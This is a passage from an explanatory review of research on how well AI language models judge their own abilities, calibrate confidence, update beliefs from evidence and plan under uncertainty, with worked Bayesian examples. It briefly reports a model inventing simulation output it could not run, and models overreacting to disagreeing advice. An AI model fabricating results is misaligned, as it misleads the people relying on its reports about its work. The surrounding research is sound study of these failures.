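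The widest gap between estimated and actual success comes from mathematics. *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (November 2026) tested a frontier model on 87 open conjectures in geometric analysis. The model's estimates of its chance of success averaged 62 percent, but it solved nine of the conjectures, or 10 percent. Its Brier score was 0.351. This score is the average squared difference between the estimated probability and the outcome (1 for solved, 0 for unsolved), so lower is better. A constant estimate of 50 percent would have scored 0.25, and a constant estimate of 10 percent about 0.09.

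Its AUROC was nevertheless 0.714. The model estimated its chance of success at 70 percent or more for 26 of the conjectures, and it solved six of those. Attempting only these 26 would have produced two thirds of the solutions with 30 percent of the attempts. These figures are rough because there were only nine solutions in total, but they illustrate how a model can be very bad at estimating its chance of success and still be useful for deciding which problems to try first.

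The table gives the average overconfidence in each test, in percentage points. Where a test has two figures, they are for its easier and harder versions.

| Model | Task | Month (2026) | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | Question answering | September | 2 and 8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Question answering | September | 16 and 19 |
| GLM-5.2 | Terminal tasks | October | 13 and 15 |
| Tmax-9B | Terminal tasks | October | 22 and 24 |
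| Qwen3.5-9B | Terminal tasks | October | 38 and 41 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 | Writing programs | October | about 20 |
| A frontier model | Open conjectures | November | 51 |

Overconfidence depends heavily on the difficulty of the test, so these figures are not a ranking of the models. A model that always said 70 percent would look overconfident on hard tasks and underconfident on easy ones. In the terminal tests, all the models lowered their estimates on the harder set, but by less than their performance fell. *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (2026) reports underconfidence in one model, which answered all 108 questions correctly with an average confidence of only 79 percent. Its AUROC could not be calculated because it gave no wrong answers. Some apparent overconfidence may therefore be a failure to notice how much difficulty varies.

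### Does better reasoning bring better self-assessment?

Models don't reliably get better at judging their own answers as their general ability improves. Ruixin Sha and colleagues tested 17 models from five series in *A trade-off between reasoning ability and metacognitive sensitivity in large language models* (January 2026). Larger models reasoned better but were not consistently better at telling their right answers from their wrong ones. In some series, the smallest models were best at this.

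Sha and colleagues attribute the problem to long reasoning. Writing out many steps helped the models solve problems but made them worse at judging the results. When the team trained small models on the reasoning of large ones, the small models also became worse at self-assessment. A plausible explanation is that a long argument makes its conclusion look almost certain, whether or not the argument is sound.

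Results on the medical test were more mixed. GPT-5 had the highest AUROC, at 0.919, but the small GPT-4.1 nano came second with 0.873, ahead of the larger GPT-4.1 mini (0.786) and the newer GPT-5 nano (0.644). So a stronger model doesn't necessarily have better discrimination than a weaker one. This supports treating self-assessment as a distinct skill, though the models are all from 2025 and 108 questions produce few errors to base the comparison on.

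Results also depend on how researchers measure confidence. According to Steyvers and Peters, the probabilities that a model assigns to possible answers usually distinguish correct from incorrect answers better than the confidence it states in words. A model that states its confidence poorly may therefore have a better internal estimate. They also point out that misplaced confidence can be a sensible strategy if it is rewarded, so an overconfident model may have learned that people prefer answers without hedging.

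### Forecasting world events

The forecasting results look very different. In September 2026, AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, a contest open to people and machines, as AFP reported in *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026). No AI had won it before. Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026) compares ten professional forecasters with the ten best bots on questions from May to August. The professional team led by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie. In spring 2025 the gap had been 20 points.

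To match professionals, a forecaster has to give high probabilities to things that happen and low ones to things that don't, and adjust for how limited the evidence is. It can't do this by saying 50 percent every time, or by being certain and often wrong. These results therefore refute any general claim that AI systems can't quantify uncertainty.

These forecasting results don't show that the same systems can judge their own work. A model that misreads the instructions for a program is likely to check the program against the same misreading, so it may be confident in a program that fails. A model that misreads a news report may also make a bad forecast, but its mistake doesn't change the event, and other forecasts can correct for it. Wilson's comparison combines the forecasts of the ten best bots, which cancels some of their individual errors, so a tie is weaker evidence about any single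 model.

A forecaster can look up how often similar events have happened. A new model has much less evidence for estimating its own abilities, because people wrote most of its training text before it existed. Feedback could make up for this, but the contract experiment suggests that a few failures are not enough.

A system can be well calibrated on world events without being able to tell which of its predictions are likely to be right. In *Quantifying Uncert-AI-nty*, Cash, Oppenheimer and Christie (2024) had ChatGPT, Google's Bard and people predict the results of American football games. ChatGPT was well calibrated, and people were slightly underconfident, but neither the chatbots nor the people could reliably tell their good picks from their bad ones. The rank correlation between confidence and being right was between 0.05 and 0.24, where 1 is perfect. A system can be well calibrated on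 football by knowing roughly how predictable the sport is, without knowing anything special about a particular game or about itself.

### Knowing and acting

A signal of likely error is useful only if it changes what a system does next. Some researchers have tested whether it does, without asking models how sure they are. *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (Ackerman, 2025) adapted tests that psychologists use with animals, which can't report their confidence but can decline a difficult trial.

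In Ackerman's Delegate Game, a model and a teammate try to get as many right answers as possible between them. The model can answer each question itself or pass it to the teammate, whose past performance it has seen. A model that can predict its own errors should delegate the questions it is likely to get wrong. Many models did this, and newer ones did it more, but the effect was weak. After adjusting for visible signs of difficulty, the correlation between a model's choice and whether it had answered correctly in an earlier test never exceeded 0.3. Using the model's answer probabilities instead of its earlier results raised the highest correlation to nearly 0.5.

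The models often relied on misleading cues instead. Several delegated questions with numerical answers, although they were better than average at those. OpenAI's models rarely delegated, even to a much better teammate. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored higher with its teammate than the better of the two would have scored alone. It did so on just two sets of questions, by 5.4 and 8.6 percentage points.

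Ackerman's Second Chance Game tests whether a model can anticipate its own answer. The model is shown a question again, told that its earlier answer was wrong, and asked for a different one. It can't see its earlier answer, so it has to work out what it would normally say and avoid it. Because models sometimes change their answers for no good reason, Ackerman compared this with a version in which the earlier answer had been "lost in transmission". Several models changed their answers more often when told they had been wrong, but at best they made about half of the extra changes that perfect self-knowledge would produce. The newest models tested date from August 2025.

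*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) makes a stronger case that models act on their confidence. Four models, including GPT-4o and Gemma 3 27B, answered 1,000 factual questions with four options each, then answered them again with a fifth option, to decline. The models' confidence in the first round predicted which questions they would decline, and its effect was about ten times as large as that of other factors, such as the type of question. A Llama model declined only 4 percent of the questions, too few to analyse, so this behaviour is not universal.

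To test whether confidence affects how often Gemma 3 27B declines to answer, Kumaran and colleagues computed the average difference in its internal activity between questions on which it was confident and questions on which it was not. They then added or subtracted this pattern while the model was answering. The model declined less often when they added the pattern and more often when they subtracted it. But they defined confidence as the gap between the model's preference for its best answer and its preference for declining, so a pattern that increases this gap would make the model decline less often even if it had little to do with a general sense of confidence. The experiment shows that the pattern controls declining, but the claim that it represents confidence rests more on their other evidence.

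Cao, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Know When They Know, but Do Not Act on It*, reach a more pessimistic conclusion. They asked nine models to rate their chances of being right before and after solving each problem. Both ratings predicted whether the answer was right, but the models did not consistently reason for longer when they were less confident. This may not be a fault, because extra reasoning helps most on problems of middling difficulty. Easy problems don't need it, and it doesn't help with problems the model can't solve. Comparing high and low confidence can't reveal that pattern.

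Their second experiment is more convincing. They built a harness around Claude Sonnet 4.6 that used its ratings to decide whether to accept an answer or try again. On 1,859 questions in science, programming and visual reasoning, the score rose from 48.3 to 56.9 percent. Making four attempts at every question and having a model combine them scored only 53.7 percent and cost almost twice as much. The gains came on low-confidence problems, where accuracy rose from 16 to 42 percent. On high-confidence problems it fell slightly, from 67 to 64 percent. So the ratings contained information that Sonnet 4.6 had not been using by itself.

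It is less clear how much of the gain came from choosing the right problems to retry. In a smaller test on 100 questions, the harness scored 47.0 percent, while retrying at random the same number of times scored 45.7 percent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The ratings were also of little use for choosing between attempts at the same problem, because they barely varied between attempts. Of the nine models, only Sonnet 4.6 passed all of the team's checks on calibration and discrimination. Gemini 3 Flash, for example, discriminated well but had an ECE above 0.46.

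These findings conflict less than their titles suggest. Kumaran and colleagues gave the models an explicit option to decline, and Barkan and colleagues asked them whether they would accept a contract. In both cases the models' choices followed their confidence fairly well. In the experiment by Cao and colleagues, nothing prompted the models to consider whether to keep working. An agent halfway through a long task is usually in that position. It may have some indication that its last step was wrong, but it is likely to carry on unless it stops to consider checking that step or its harness prompts it to.

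## Do AI systems revise their beliefs when evidence turns against them?

When evidence contradicts their beliefs, recent models usually revise them in the right direction, but often by the wrong amount. In an October 2026 test on real biological data, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol changed their estimates by more than the evidence justified. Older models grew more confident of winning a debate as it went on, even against copies of themselves.

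### How far a belief should move

Bayes' rule gives the right size for a change of belief. For two rival hypotheses, its simplest form is

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio,

where the likelihood ratio is how many times likelier the new observation is under one hypothesis than under the other.

Suppose a player is 80 percent sure that a game follows rule A and gives rule B the other 20 percent, so the odds are 4 to 1 in favour of A. The player then sees something ten times as likely under B as under A. The odds become 4 to 10, and the probability of A falls to 4/14, or about 29 percent. If the observation were only twice as likely under B, the odds would be 4 to 2, and the player should still favour A, at 67 percent.

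Warrier and colleagues called for "flexible" belief updating, but a player can be too flexible. A player who is still 80 percent sure of A after the first observation is holding on to a rule that the evidence has made unlikely, while one who drops A after the second is overreacting to a weak objection. Training a model to change its mind more readily could reduce the first error but increase the second, and a test in which changing one's mind is always right would not detect that increase. Belief-R, one of several benchmarks described in *A Benchmark and Layered Evaluation Protocol for Evidence-Grounded Shared Belief Updating* (2026), therefore tests both whether models retract conclusions that no longer hold and whether they avoid unnecessary changes.

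### A test that needs no answer key

Researchers can also check whether a model's beliefs are coherent without knowing which hypothesis is true. Suppose the observation in the example has a 5 percent chance of appearing under A and a 50 percent chance under B. Before looking, the player should expect to see it with probability 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.14. If it appears, belief in A falls to 0.286. If it doesn't, belief in A rises to 0.8 × 0.95 / 0.86 = 0.884. The average of the two, weighted by their chances, is

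0.14 × 0.286 + 0.86 × 0.884 = 0.8,

which is the player's present belief. A coherent believer may expect to change its mind, but it can't expect to end up more confident on average, or less. If it could, it should change its belief now. Mathematicians call a quantity that behaves like this a martingale.

He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, applied this test to six models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1. The models reasoned about forecasting questions, contested opinions from the online forum r/ChangeMyView, and whether a conference had accepted a paper. A second model read their reasoning and estimated how strongly they believed a claim at each step. The team then fitted a line,

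change in belief = M × earlier belief + constant.

M is zero for a coherent believer. If M is positive, beliefs that start high tend to rise relative to those that start low, a pattern called belief entrenchment. When a model reasoned alone, M was positive in 51 of 54 combinations of model, prompt and subject, and statistically significant in 48 of those. M averaged 0.103 on r/ChangeMyView, so a model that started at 80 percent gained about two percentage points more per step than one that started at 60 percent. Prompting models to think critically made almost no difference. In forecasting, the combinations with M furthest from zero also tended to make less accurate predictions.

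Random errors in reading the models' beliefs can't explain these results, because they would make M negative. If the second model read a belief as too high at one step, it would probably read it as lower at the next. But a model might begin cautiously out of habit and state its actual belief only at the end, so its confidence would appear to grow even though its belief hadn't changed. The test also detects only beliefs that drift predictably, so a model that ignored all evidence would pass it perfectly because its beliefs would never move.

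### Clinging to a view and giving in to criticism

Debates provide a simple case of predictable drift. Prasad and Nguyen (2025), in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, staged 60 debates among ten models on six policy questions. After each of its three speeches, each side privately estimated its chance of winning. Because only one side can win, well-calibrated estimates would average 50 percent throughout. The estimates averaged 72.9 percent after the opening speeches and 83.3 percent after the last, and in 61.7 percent of the debates both sides' final estimates were above 75 percent.

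Prasad and Nguyen call this last result a logical impossibility, which is a little too strong. Each side made its estimate before reading the other's latest speech, so the two had slightly different evidence and could reasonably disagree. But neither that difference nor a belief that the opponent was a weaker model can explain why average confidence was so far above 50 percent, or why it rose. When models debated copies of themselves, their confidence still rose from 64.1 to 75.2 percent. When the prompt stated that their chance of winning was exactly 50 percent, their average confidence began at 50 percent and rose to 57.1.

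People are overconfident too, at least at the start of a debate. College debaters in an earlier study put their chances of winning at 65 percent on average, though their estimates varied far more than the models' did. The debate experiment may exaggerate the problem, since a model told to defend one side might just be playing a confident debater. The models it tested, which include Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini from early 2025, are also old by now.

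Another experiment found models both sticking to their first answers and giving in to criticism. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) asked Google's Gemma 3 12B which of two latitudes belonged to a city. They then gave it advice from a fictional second model, along with that model's supposed accuracy, and let it answer again. Gemma could see its first answer in half of the conditions, and in the other half the researchers replaced it with "xx".

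Gemma changed its answer 32.5 percent of the time when its first answer was hidden, but only 13.1 percent of the time when it was shown. Seeing its own answer, without any advice, left Gemma 21 points more confident than it should have been, although the answer contained no new information about the city. Gemma wasn't just copying what it was shown, because when the team replaced its first answer with a wrong one in a very easy task about even numbers, it corrected the error in about three quarters of cases.

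Opposing advice had too much influence. Suppose a model is 75 percent sure of its answer and an adviser with 70 percent accuracy disagrees. Under Bayes' rule, the odds that the answer is right fall from 3:1 to 9:7, so the model should still be 56 percent sure and keep its answer. When Gemma couldn't see its first answer, disagreement lowered its confidence by an average of 2.58 times as much as Bayes' rule allows. A fall that large would leave the model in this example only about 27 percent sure. Advice that agreed with Gemma had roughly the right effect.

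Even when the adviser who disagreed was only 50 percent accurate, no better than chance, Gemma switched its answer more often than not unless its initial confidence was above about 77 percent. Some switching would happen anyway, because a model's answers vary from one attempt to the next, but this variation alone shouldn't make it abandon its preferred answer more than half of the time.

The two errors can mask each other. When Gemma could see its own answer and the adviser disagreed, it ended only about nine points too confident, because the boost from seeing its answer nearly offset its overreaction to the advice. An experiment with only that condition would have suggested that Gemma weighed evidence fairly well. GPT-4o made both errors too. The reasoning model o1-preview also stuck to answers it could see, but the team couldn't get the token probabilities to test it for overreaction.

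Whether a model keeps or abandons its view therefore seems to depend heavily on the situation. The debaters could see their own speeches and had a side to defend. Gemma changed its view most readily when it had no record of that view and a source with a stated accuracy directly contradicted it. This makes it hard to describe a model as simply stubborn or sycophantic. *BASIL* (2025), a method for measuring sycophancy, addresses this by comparing how far a model moves with how far it should move given its own stated probabilities, so a model that changes its mind for a good reason doesn't count as sycophantic.

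### Updating from a series of clues

Twenty Questions is useful for studying belief revision because each answer should rule out some possibilities. With 16 equally likely candidates, an ideal yes-or-no question raises the probability of the true answer from 1/16 to 1/8, whatever the reply. If the probability a model assigns to the true answer barely moves after a helpful reply, the problem is how the model updates, not the question it asked.

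*Measuring Belief Updates in Curious Agents* tracks this probability from turn to turn, using the model's token probabilities, which are the chances it gives to each possible next piece of text. Qwen3 models had trouble updating their beliefs even when the study controlled for the quality of the questions. *Intrinsic Credit Assignment for Long Horizon Interaction* (2026) uses a similar measure on small Qwen3 models. It takes the logarithm of the ratio of the new probability to the old one, which is positive when a turn brings the model closer to the truth.

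*Reflection-Bench* includes belief updating as one of seven tests adapted from cognitive psychology. Even the best of the 16 models tested were weak at meta-reflection, which here means recognising a pattern across many experiences. Suppose two slot machines swap their payoffs every ten rounds. A player that updates its beliefs well will notice each swap soon after it happens, but one that is good at meta-reflection will learn to expect the next swap.

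Reasoning makes a large difference to these results. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) tested models in ProteinWorld, a game in which the player must work out which of eight fictional classes a protein belongs to. The prompt gives each class's starting probability and a mathematical description of the results it tends to produce, so a program can calculate the correct probabilities after every experiment. Without reasoning, models ended up giving the true class a probability at least 30 percentage points lower than the program did. With reasoning, Gemma 4 31B matched the program. In the paper's version of Twenty Questions, it also kept its beliefs mostly consistent with its own judgements for up to ten questions.

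A harder version of ProteinWorld can't be solved exactly by hand. Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly identified the need for a simulation but couldn't run one, so it made up the output. When it could run Python, it wrote a proper simulation and did as well as the program. Models from 2025 and 2026 can evidently apply Bayes' rule if they have time to reason and the right tools, so poor updating isn't simply a lack of mathematical ability. But ProteinWorld supplies the list of hypotheses and the exact strength of the evidence, which are usually the hard parts.

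### Judging the strength of real evidence

Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, let the models judge how strong the evidence was. Their benchmark contains hypotheses from three areas of biology, such as that a certain drug lowers the activity of a certain gene in one kind of cancer cell. The models estimated the probability of each hypothesis before seeing any evidence, then updated their estimates as up to 16 results from related experiments accumulated. The team knew from real data whether each hypothesis had held up.

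They measured each change of belief in decibans, which are ten times the base-10 logarithm of the ratio of the new odds to the old odds. In the example of rules A and B, the observation that was ten times more likely under B is worth 10 decibans against A. The team then checked how much the odds of a hypothesis being true actually changed when a model changed its belief by a given amount, and summarised this with a slope, β. The model's updates are the right size on average if β is 1 and too large if it is below 1.

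Every model overreacted. A Qwen3 model that answered without reasoning overreacted the most, with a β of 0.13. When it multiplied the odds by ten, the outcomes justified multiplying them by only about 1.35. A version of Qwen3 that the team had trained for the task overreacted the least, with a β of 0.89, and Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were somewhere in between. On average, all the models raised their estimates after supporting results, lowered them after opposing ones and changed them very little after inconclusive ones, so their updates went in the right direction but were too large.

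One possible reason is that models count related findings as if they were independent. If two results each favour a hypothesis by ten to one, together they multiply its odds by 100 only if the second adds as much evidence as the first. If the second largely repeats the first, they multiply the odds by not much more than ten. The models also misjudged relevance. In the drug experiments, Opus 5 gave more weight to genome-wide summaries than to specific measurements that were more relevant to the hypothesis. Qwen3 without reasoning was also inconsistent. The combined effect of a supporting and an opposing result should equal the sum of their separate effects, but it differed from that sum by 7.54 decibans, a factor of almost six in the odds.

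These results also help separate poor updating from poor priors. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were no more accurate overall than a forecaster that always gave 50 percent, largely because they rated too few of the hypotheses as likely to be true. That part of the failure comes from their priors, since the team had chosen the hypotheses so that half were true, which the models could not have inferred. But β compares updates that start from similar beliefs, so poor priors can't explain the overreaction. The most accurate model in the study, another that the team had trained, still updated poorly, with a β of only 0.41.

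Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol date from the summer of 2026, and their developers have since released stronger models. These may overreact less, as many other weaknesses have shrunk. The test also presents each result in a tidy standard form, and models might weigh evidence differently during a long investigation of their own.

### What counts as a model's belief?

Some of the disagreement between these experiments may come from differences in what they measure. Prasad and Nguyen asked models for a probability, as did Igoe's team. Kumaran's team and the Twenty Questions studies used token probabilities, and He's team had a second model interpret what the first one wrote. A token probability shows what a model believes at the moment it answers, without further thought. The ProteinWorld results suggest that a model that does badly on this measure might do well if it had time to think.

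A model may not have one stable belief to measure. Filbry and colleagues tested whether models gave probabilities that would let a bookmaker guarantee a profit through a set of bets called a Dutch book. For example, someone who gives a 60 percent chance to an event and a 50 percent chance to its opposite should be willing to pay $1.10 for two bets that together return exactly $1. When the researchers asked related questions in separate chats, they could build a Dutch book in more than half of the 30 scenarios for nearly every model and type of question. When they asked the questions in a single chat, the rate fell to 10 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one scenario in 30 for Gemma 4 31B.

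Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, found something similar within a single question. They had two models, a version of Gemma and DeepSeek V3.2, write several separate lines of reasoning about the same case and asked for a probability after each. About half of the variation in the answers came from which line of reasoning the model had written. Experiments that compare a model's belief before and after evidence therefore need a control group with no evidence, because random variation can otherwise look like a change of mind. Kumaran and colleagues had such a control, in which Gemma saw neither advice nor its earlier answer.

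Smolin and Wilder's study mainly tested whether a model's stated probability predicts what it will do. They asked each model 16 questions about every case, some calling for a probability and others for a decision. The cases involved screening for kidney disease, finding the hidden enemy in the party game Werewolf, and predicting the results of social science experiments. For the best models, a single stated probability predicted the other answers over 90 percent as well as all the remaining answers combined. It was much less predictive for weaker models, whose decisions often changed when the prompt described the same choice as a bet. This change in wording had little effect on GPT-5.6 Terra.

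*When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) applies a stricter standard, under which a model's stated belief should include all the information it has about an outcome when it acts. Models from OpenAI, Meta and DeepSeek fell short on heart disease cases, where their actions reflected some information missing from their stated probabilities. The strongest models' stated beliefs and actions now seem to agree fairly well, at least in one-off decisions. But Smolin and Wilder didn't test whether the two change together when evidence turns against a belief partway through a task.

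### Noticing, finding an alternative and acting

A model that keeps relying on a false rule may not have noticed that anything was wrong, may have noticed but failed to think of a better rule, or may have found a better rule and not used it. A study of children and locked boxes helps tell these failures apart.

*Learning Mental Models From Unreliable Evidence* (Qin, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed an experiment in which 100 children aged 7 to 10 had five minutes to open five boxes with 13 keys. In a video, a teacher told them that each key opens the box of the same colour, and demonstrated this on the only box for which it was true. In fact, the number on the key had to match the number of shapes on the box, and the children had to pick up a box to count its shapes. Even the right key sometimes failed. Two thirds of the children opened every box, but only 15 percent then applied the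 true rule to new boxes. A player can therefore succeed at the task by finding out which key opens which box, without replacing the false belief.

Unreliable keys make it harder to know when to give up a rule. If the right key works 70 percent of the time, a failure is about 3.3 times as likely with a wrong key as with the right one. A player who was 80 percent sure of the key should still be about 55 percent sure after one failure, and should probably try it again. The children often did try again, and Qin and colleagues could explain their behaviour well only with a model that partly allowed for faulty keys and kept inventing new rules.

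The team gave a version of the task to GPT-5.2, GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek V3.2 in a harness that handled much of the revision. Each model wrote its hypotheses as short programs that predicted which keys would open which boxes. The harness checked the programs against the results, prompted the model to rewrite the one that fitted worst, and chose the most informative key to try next. The model therefore didn't have to detect that a hypothesis had failed or decide how to respond, and mainly had to produce a better one.

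DeepSeek V3.2 never found the true rule, even when it had a full description of every box and the right keys always worked. Instead, it combined partial rules, as in a program that accepted a key if either its shape or its number matched the box. This looks like a clear failure to generate an alternative, and better updating wouldn't have helped, since Bayes' rule only moves probability among the hypotheses a player already has. GPT-5.2 did better. In one run, it counted the shapes on all the boxes and worked out the number rule, but the first key it tried failed despite being correct. It kept the rule, opened another box, and then succeeded with the same key.

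GPT-5.2 didn't always abandon the teacher's rule completely. In another run, its final program matched numbers where it could but still used colour for keys without a number, which was enough to open all the boxes. The models always tried the colour rule first, while 21 of the 100 children began with a key of a different colour. The comparison with children is uneven, because the models' prompt for this version included a reminder that the right key might fail, and because their training data may have included descriptions of the original experiment. Qin and colleagues haven't yet tested adults under the same conditions.

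In most other experiments, the model has to do every step itself, so the cause of a failure is harder to identify. A researcher could test for noticing by asking the model, after each observation, whether its current rule had predicted it. To test whether the model lacks an alternative, the researcher could offer the true rule as one of several options. If the model adopts it at once, its difficulty was finding the rule. AutumnBench's models sometimes noticed that an observation contradicted their rule but kept using it. In the ARC-AGI-3 game ka59, Claude Opus 4.7 added a new rule to its mistaken theory.

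If a model revised its belief about a rule but failed to act on the revision, its next action would not match its stated belief. To detect this mismatch, a researcher would have to ask for the model's belief at many points during a long task and compare each answer with the action that follows. However, asking might change the result, because stating doubt about a rule may make the model more likely to stop using it.

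## Could better priors do the whole job?

In theory, a system with the right prior and unlimited computing power would choose good experiments, track its uncertainty and revise its beliefs correctly. Real systems have limited computing power and often the wrong hypotheses, so a good prior doesn't seem to be enough for them. A 2021 study tested a program that learned new games about as fast as people do. When its designers made it explore at random but left its prior unchanged, it failed at many of the games.

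### Planning that includes one's own uncertainty

Suppose a player can press one of two buttons. Button A always gives 6 points. Button B gives either 10 points every time or nothing every time, and the player thinks there is a 40 percent chance that it gives 10. A single press of B is worth 4 points on average, so a player who thinks only about the next press will always choose A.

With three presses left, the player should try B first. There is a 40 percent chance of earning 30 points and a 60 percent chance of earning nothing on the first press and then 12 points from A, which makes 19.2 points on average. Pressing A three times earns 18. With two presses left, trying B earns 11.6 points on average and pressing A twice earns 12, so the player should stay with A.

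To get this right, the player has to treat its own uncertainty as part of its situation, which is called Bayes-adaptive planning. *A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) traces this formulation to work that Duff published in 2002. An ordinary planner considers the state of the world, s, such as where everything is on a grid. A Bayes-adaptive planner adds its belief, b, which is the probability it gives to each possible set of rules. *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning via Deep, Sparse Sampling* (2019) calls the combination of the two a hyper-state. The value of the best plan with n steps left, in a slightly simplified version of the equation in the survey *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016), is

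V_n(s, b) = max_a [ R(s, b, a) + γ Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, b, a) V_(n−1)(s′, b′) ].

R is the immediate reward the player expects from action a. P is the probability that the action leads to state s′, averaged over all the rules the player considers possible, and b′ is the player's belief after applying Bayes' rule to what it saw. The discount γ lies between 0 and 1, and values below 1 make later rewards count for less. In the button example, γ is 1.

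The value of the next step depends on the new belief, b′. An action that gives no immediate reward can therefore be the best choice if what the player learns from it leads to better decisions later. *A Greedy Approximation of Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Probably Optimistic Transition Model* (2013) also notes that such a planner considers how its actions will affect its knowledge. The planner needs no separate exploration bonus like the one in UCB. The equation already includes all three skills that Warrier and colleagues listed. The planner's uncertainty is b, it revises its beliefs when b becomes b′, and it chooses experiments as it chooses any other action.

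This also applies to AutumnBench, although its exploration phase has no rewards. The briefing tells players what kind of test to expect, so what they learn has value because it will help them in the test. Exploring carries no penalty, so an ideal planner would have no reason to stop while anything useful was left to learn. *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries* notes that a player could in theory explore forever, and relies on limited resources to prevent this.

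The equation shows that, with unlimited computing power, good experiments require no knowledge beyond what is in the prior. But a prior isn't enough by itself, since something has to apply Bayes' rule and search through the possible futures. The ideal planner arguably has metacognition built in, because it monitors its own uncertainty and uses it to decide what to do.

### Bad experiments from bad priors

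When the player tries button B depends on its prior. If it gives B a 10 percent chance of being the good kind, trying B is worthwhile only with at least 14 presses left. At 1 percent, it needs at least 149 presses left. A player that is certain B pays nothing will never press it, however well the player plans and however long the game lasts.

The models' neglect of waiting in AutumnBench may have the same cause. According to Warrier and colleagues, the models formed and tested hypotheses, but their written reasoning suggests that they overlooked resets and no-ops as ways to gain information. If a model assumes that nothing changes unless it acts, waiting will seem useless, as it did to the player who never suspected that the lamp could come on by itself.

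People make the same kind of mistake. In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games* (Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018), 30 people played a simple game with a robot, a princess and hidden rewards. The players assumed that the princess was the goal and went straight to her, which ended the game. A program that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward. The players' choice was sensible given what they believed, but to do better they would have had to suspect that there was something else to find.

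However, a bad prior can't explain every bad experiment. In the AutumnBench world with the wandering blue cell, Claude 4 Sonnet considered whether the cell might move by itself, but tested the idea with the wrong action. A researcher could separate the two problems by telling a model that objects may move on their own, without mentioning that it can wait. If the model starts to wait, its prior was at fault. If it accepts the information but still never waits, it has trouble turning a hypothesis into a test.

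### Learning how to learn

It would be very hard to write down the right prior for every unfamiliar world, but a system may be able to learn one by practising on many different tasks, which is called meta-learning. In *Meta-Learned Models of Cognition*, Binz, Dasgupta and colleagues (2023) give the example of a biologist who has found three insects of a new species, measuring 16, 12 and 15 cm, and wants to predict the length of the next one. The biologist assumes that the average lengths of insect species vary around 10 cm with a standard deviation of 3 cm, and that individuals vary around their species' average with a standard deviation of 2 cm. Bayes' rule then predicts a length of 13.8 cm, with a standard deviation of about 2.3 cm. This prediction lies between the prior mean of 10 cm and the three insects' average of 14.3 cm.

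A neural network can learn to make such predictions without anyone programming Bayes' rule into it. In training, it is given a few lengths from each of many simulated species and predicts the next one, scoring well if it gave the true length a high probability. No method has a better average score on this task than Bayes' rule, so training moves the network's predictions towards those of Bayes' rule. Training may not find the best solution, but Binz and colleagues report that networks trained this way often come very close. They add that the method can work even when exact Bayesian calculation would take too long, or when nobody can state the problem precisely enough to calculate anything.

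The network's weights stay fixed after training. When it adjusts its prediction after each insect from a new species, it is revising its beliefs, but the ability to do so was already in the weights. This makes it hard to say whether belief revision is a separate skill or part of what the network learned in training. The field's terminology doesn't settle the question, because many papers on metacognition in language models are, as Liu and colleagues note, about forms of meta-learning.

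The same approach can teach a system to explore. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023) describes AdA, an agent trained in a vast range of computer-generated 3D worlds and games, some of which required experiments or the use of tools. AdA could attempt a task several times. The world reset between attempts, but AdA kept its memory, so it could use what it had learned in the next attempt. This kind of training can reward an agent for experimenting early, without anyone telling it which experiments to run.

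Today's reasoning models are in a sense successors to AdA, because developers also train them by trial and reward on large numbers of tasks. If GPT-6 Astra learned from such training how to explore the ARC-AGI-3 games, it already had its skill at experimenting when it first played them. Someone who thinks better priors are enough could reasonably count that skill as a better prior.

But a meta-learned method works well only on problems like those it trained on. As Binz and colleagues point out, no learning method is better than any other when averaged over all possible problems. Suppose the biologist comes across three snakes, each 300 cm long, and applies the insect assumptions to them. Bayes' rule predicts that the next snake will measure 263 cm, give or take 2.3 cm. Any biologist would see that the assumptions were wrong, but nothing in the calculation indicates this.

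### Limited computation and missing hypotheses

The argument that better priors would be enough assumes unlimited computing power, because the calculation grows very quickly as a player looks further ahead. If the player has eight actions to choose from and each can have two results, the next step can go 16 ways. Ten steps ahead, there are about a trillion possible futures, each with its own belief.

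Practical planners therefore take shortcuts. *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning using Sample-Based Search* (2012) introduced BAMCP, an algorithm that picks possible sets of rules at random according to its current belief and simulates what would happen under each. It could handle larger problems than earlier methods. Its choices approach the ideal ones as the number of simulations grows, but *Active Reinforcement Learning with Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2018) explains that it is certain to reach them only with infinitely many. A real planner has to stop sooner, so it needs a way to decide which futures to examine and when to stop.

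Deciding what to think about is called metareasoning. *Truly Self-Improving Agents Require Intrinsic Metacognitive Learning* (Liu and van der Schaar, 2025) traces AI research on it to the early 1980s. The paper cites Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald (1991) for the field's central distinction between the computations that solve a problem and the control of those computations. Control is needed because thinking takes time and computation.

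For example, suppose a player is 60 percent sure that the left-hand key is the correct one, that choosing correctly is worth 10 points, and that a minute's thought would show which key is correct. Acting at once earns 6 points on average, so thinking first gains 4 points, minus the value of the minute. If the player is already 95 percent sure, thinking gains only half a point. A player with unlimited computing power never faces this choice, because its thinking takes no time. The theoretical argument for priors is about a player of that kind, so it leaves out the problem that metareasoning is meant to solve.

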